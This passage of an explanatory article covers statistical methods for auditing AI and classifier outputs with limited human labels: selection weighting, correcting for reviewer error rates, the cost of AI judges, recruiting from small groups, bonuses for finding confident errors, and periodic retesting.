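The estimate is most precise when each item's chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it. If the label is one annotator's yes/no vote and the model correctly predicts the share p who say yes, that typical error is √(p(1 − p)), so the chances should be proportional to predicted disagreement, as in the square-root rule. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so for yes/no labels Zrnic and Candès base the chances on the model's own uncertainty, then mix them with equal chances for all items. With a budget of 1,000 labels for 10,000 prompts, a half-and-half mix gives every prompt at least a 5% chance, so no correction is multiplied by more than 20.

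They tested the method on data that already had all the labels, and measured how many labels it saved at the same interval width.

| What they estimated | Labels saved compared with random choice and no predictions | Labels saved compared with random choice and the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
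| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

In three of the four rows, most of the saving comes from using predictions at all. For Biden's approval, about 20 random labels or about 15 chosen ones, combined with predictions, are as useful as 100 random labels alone. These models predicted their targets fairly well, but a developer using one of today's predictors of disagreement over chatbot answers would probably save much less.

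Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that choosing items by the model's uncertainty did worse than random choice when that uncertainty was a poor guide to the model's errors. This can happen with language models that overstate their confidence, since an item the model is wrongly sure about has a tiny chance of selection and gets an enormous weight if it is selected. They use some early labels to estimate how good the uncertainty scores are, and make the chances of selection more equal when the scores are bad. In their tests, this was almost never worse than random choice. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn how the chance of selection should best depend on uncertainty. When they compared how common an enlarged heart is in older and younger patients, their estimate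 was about as precise as one from nearly three times as many random labels.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for anyone looking for rare problems. Its method picks each new item from everything still unlabelled and updates the model as labels arrive. The method beat random choice on five of seven datasets and lost on two. The researchers left an eighth dataset, with 223 frauds among 142,404 card transactions, out of this comparison because the intervals were wrong. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 63–82% of the time for the three methods that used predictions to choose items, compared with 92% for random choice.

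The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraud. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples that missed all 39 made the fraud rate look too low and the estimate look too certain. Every transaction had at least half the chance of selection it would have had in a random sample, so a minimum chance doesn't by itself make the interval trustworthy. A developer who expects only a few problems should keep part of the budget for a plain random sample and calculate an exact interval from that.

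### Mistakes the reviewers share

All these methods assume that the labels are right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that active statistical inference is unbiased only if the labels are completely accurate. It models reviewers who catch an AI mistake with a probability that depends on their effort and otherwise accept the AI's answer. If reviewers approve a persuasive wrong answer, weighting it differently doesn't correct for the mistake, because they recorded no problem.

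Developers can correct for this if they know how often reviewers err. If reviewers catch a share r of real problems and wrongly report a share f of good answers, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Suppose reviewers catch half of the real problems and raise false alarms on 1% of good answers. A measured problem rate of 3% among unflagged prompts then means a true rate of (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.5 − 0.01) = 4.1%, or about 330 hidden problems instead of 240. False alarms matter most when problems are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly reports 0.1% of the rest, about half of the reported violations are false.

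To learn r and f, the developer needs better judgments on some of the same items, from experts or from people who check the facts against sources. These checks have to include a random sample of the answers that the ordinary reviewers passed unanimously, because a mistake that every reviewer made doesn't produce a split vote.

Expert review is expensive. If an expert review costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, 100 of them cost as much as the whole 1,000-prompt audit. At a true rate of 4.1%, 100 random unflagged prompts would contain only about four real problems, which is far too few to estimate r well but might be enough to show what kind of mistake the reviewers are making. Experts also can't settle matters of taste, such as whether an answer should have been shorter.

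An AI judge can reduce the cost of ordinary reviews. Pinterest uses a language model to label its daily samples for about 95% less than human review would cost, and checks the model against items that policy experts have labelled. But the developer must also measure the judge's r and f, which can take more human labels than the judge saves. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compared 56 pairings of a model and a judge on a knowledge test. Even with unlimited AI judgments, only six pairings needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

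### People outside the pool

The rule about zero chances applies to people as well as prompts. If a developer recruits nobody from a group, no weighting of the existing votes will recover that group's opinion. The remedy is to recruit from each group separately. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population, so recruiting 50 members directly is much cheaper, provided the developer can find them. Their votes should still count for only 5% in any estimate for the whole population.

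A sample of fifty people from a group is enough to detect a widespread objection but not to measure it precisely. If the group is evenly split, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. By the rule of three, if none of 60 sampled members objects to an answer, up to 5% of the group still might, with 95% confidence. Most of the cost is recruiting and paying people, and each additional group adds its own recruitment costs.

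*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a way to divide a human labeling budget across groups. A language model predicts how people with a given demographic profile would label a text, and a second model predicts how wrong those labels will be. The method collects more human labels from groups with larger predicted errors, keeps every chance of selection above zero, and calculates a separate confidence interval for each group. This could save money on groups whose labels the language model already predicts well. However, the method can only collect labels from people the developer can reach, and it won't find disagreements that cut across the recorded demographics.

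### Paying people to find confident errors

As Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* notes, a system that asks people only when it is unsure leaves its confident errors unchecked. A random audit can be very slow to find them. If one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier catches 95% of such pages, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed.

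That calculation comes from *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, who paid people to look for errors instead. Crowdworkers submitted web pages that they thought a classifier would get wrong, and trusted judges checked them. The base payment was about a cent, with a bonus of up to 50 cents for an error. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence, so workers earned more for a harmful page that it had confidently called harmless than for a borderline one.

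The team needed several attempts to get the task right. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the team showed them the classifier's label immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that it had labeled hateful, because these were much easier to find. Some also cheated by disputing every label. The team then created separate tasks for finding missed hate speech and finding false alarms.

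In the final version, the hate speech classifier got 27% of the pages workers submitted wrong, compared with 9% in a random check spread evenly across confidence levels. For a classifier of adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with full confidence. Many of the errors also seemed to follow patterns, which makes them more useful than isolated mistakes.

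At 27%, the judges check about four pages per error, compared with 11 in the random check. This comparison leaves out the time workers spent searching, so it doesn't show that the method takes less work overall. The submitted pages also can't be used to estimate how common the errors are, because nobody knows each page's chance of being submitted, which is needed to weight the pages.

A developer could use the same idea to find disputes by paying people a bonus for prompts that divide a panel of annotators when the predictor had predicted agreement. Checking each submission would take several votes, so with five annotators at a dollar each, it would cost $5 before any bonus. The developer would also have to stop people from submitting near-copies of a prompt that had already earned a bonus.

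Other methods narrow down where to look. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divides the data into groups of similar items, has people label a few from each, and then collects more labels from the groups where confident errors turn up. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives crowdworkers simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, so that they can search for exceptions. These searches are best for finding kinds of failure that a developer hadn't thought of, and a random audit can then estimate how common each kind is.

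### Retesting the predictor

A predictor can get worse as users, models and annotators change, and one that learns only from the items it selected may never correct its misses. Regular tests on new random prompts address both problems. Each prompt needs several votes. At five votes each, 200 prompts would take 1,000 judgments, or $1,000 at a dollar apiece. The developer can use these judgments first to test the predictor and then to retrain it, and draw new prompts for the next round.

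Small audits detect only large changes. If the problem rate among unflagged prompts doubled from 3% to 6%, two audits of 200 prompts each could easily miss it, and the developer would need about 750 prompts in each audit for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5–6.5% of the usual rate by labeling 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area, but that many human labels would be hard to afford.

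Frequent checks also produce false alarms. In ten separate rounds with 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate. It is also a mistake to keep adding labels to one audit and stop as soon as the result looks good, because ordinary intervals rely on the developer fixing the sample size in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks the results and whenever they stop. Such intervals are usually wider than ordinary ones with the same number of labels.

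When Pinterest replaces the model that supplies its risk scores, it runs the estimate with both the old and new scores. The two results should agree within their uncertainty, whichever scores are better. A larger gap would suggest a fault in the sampling or the weights.
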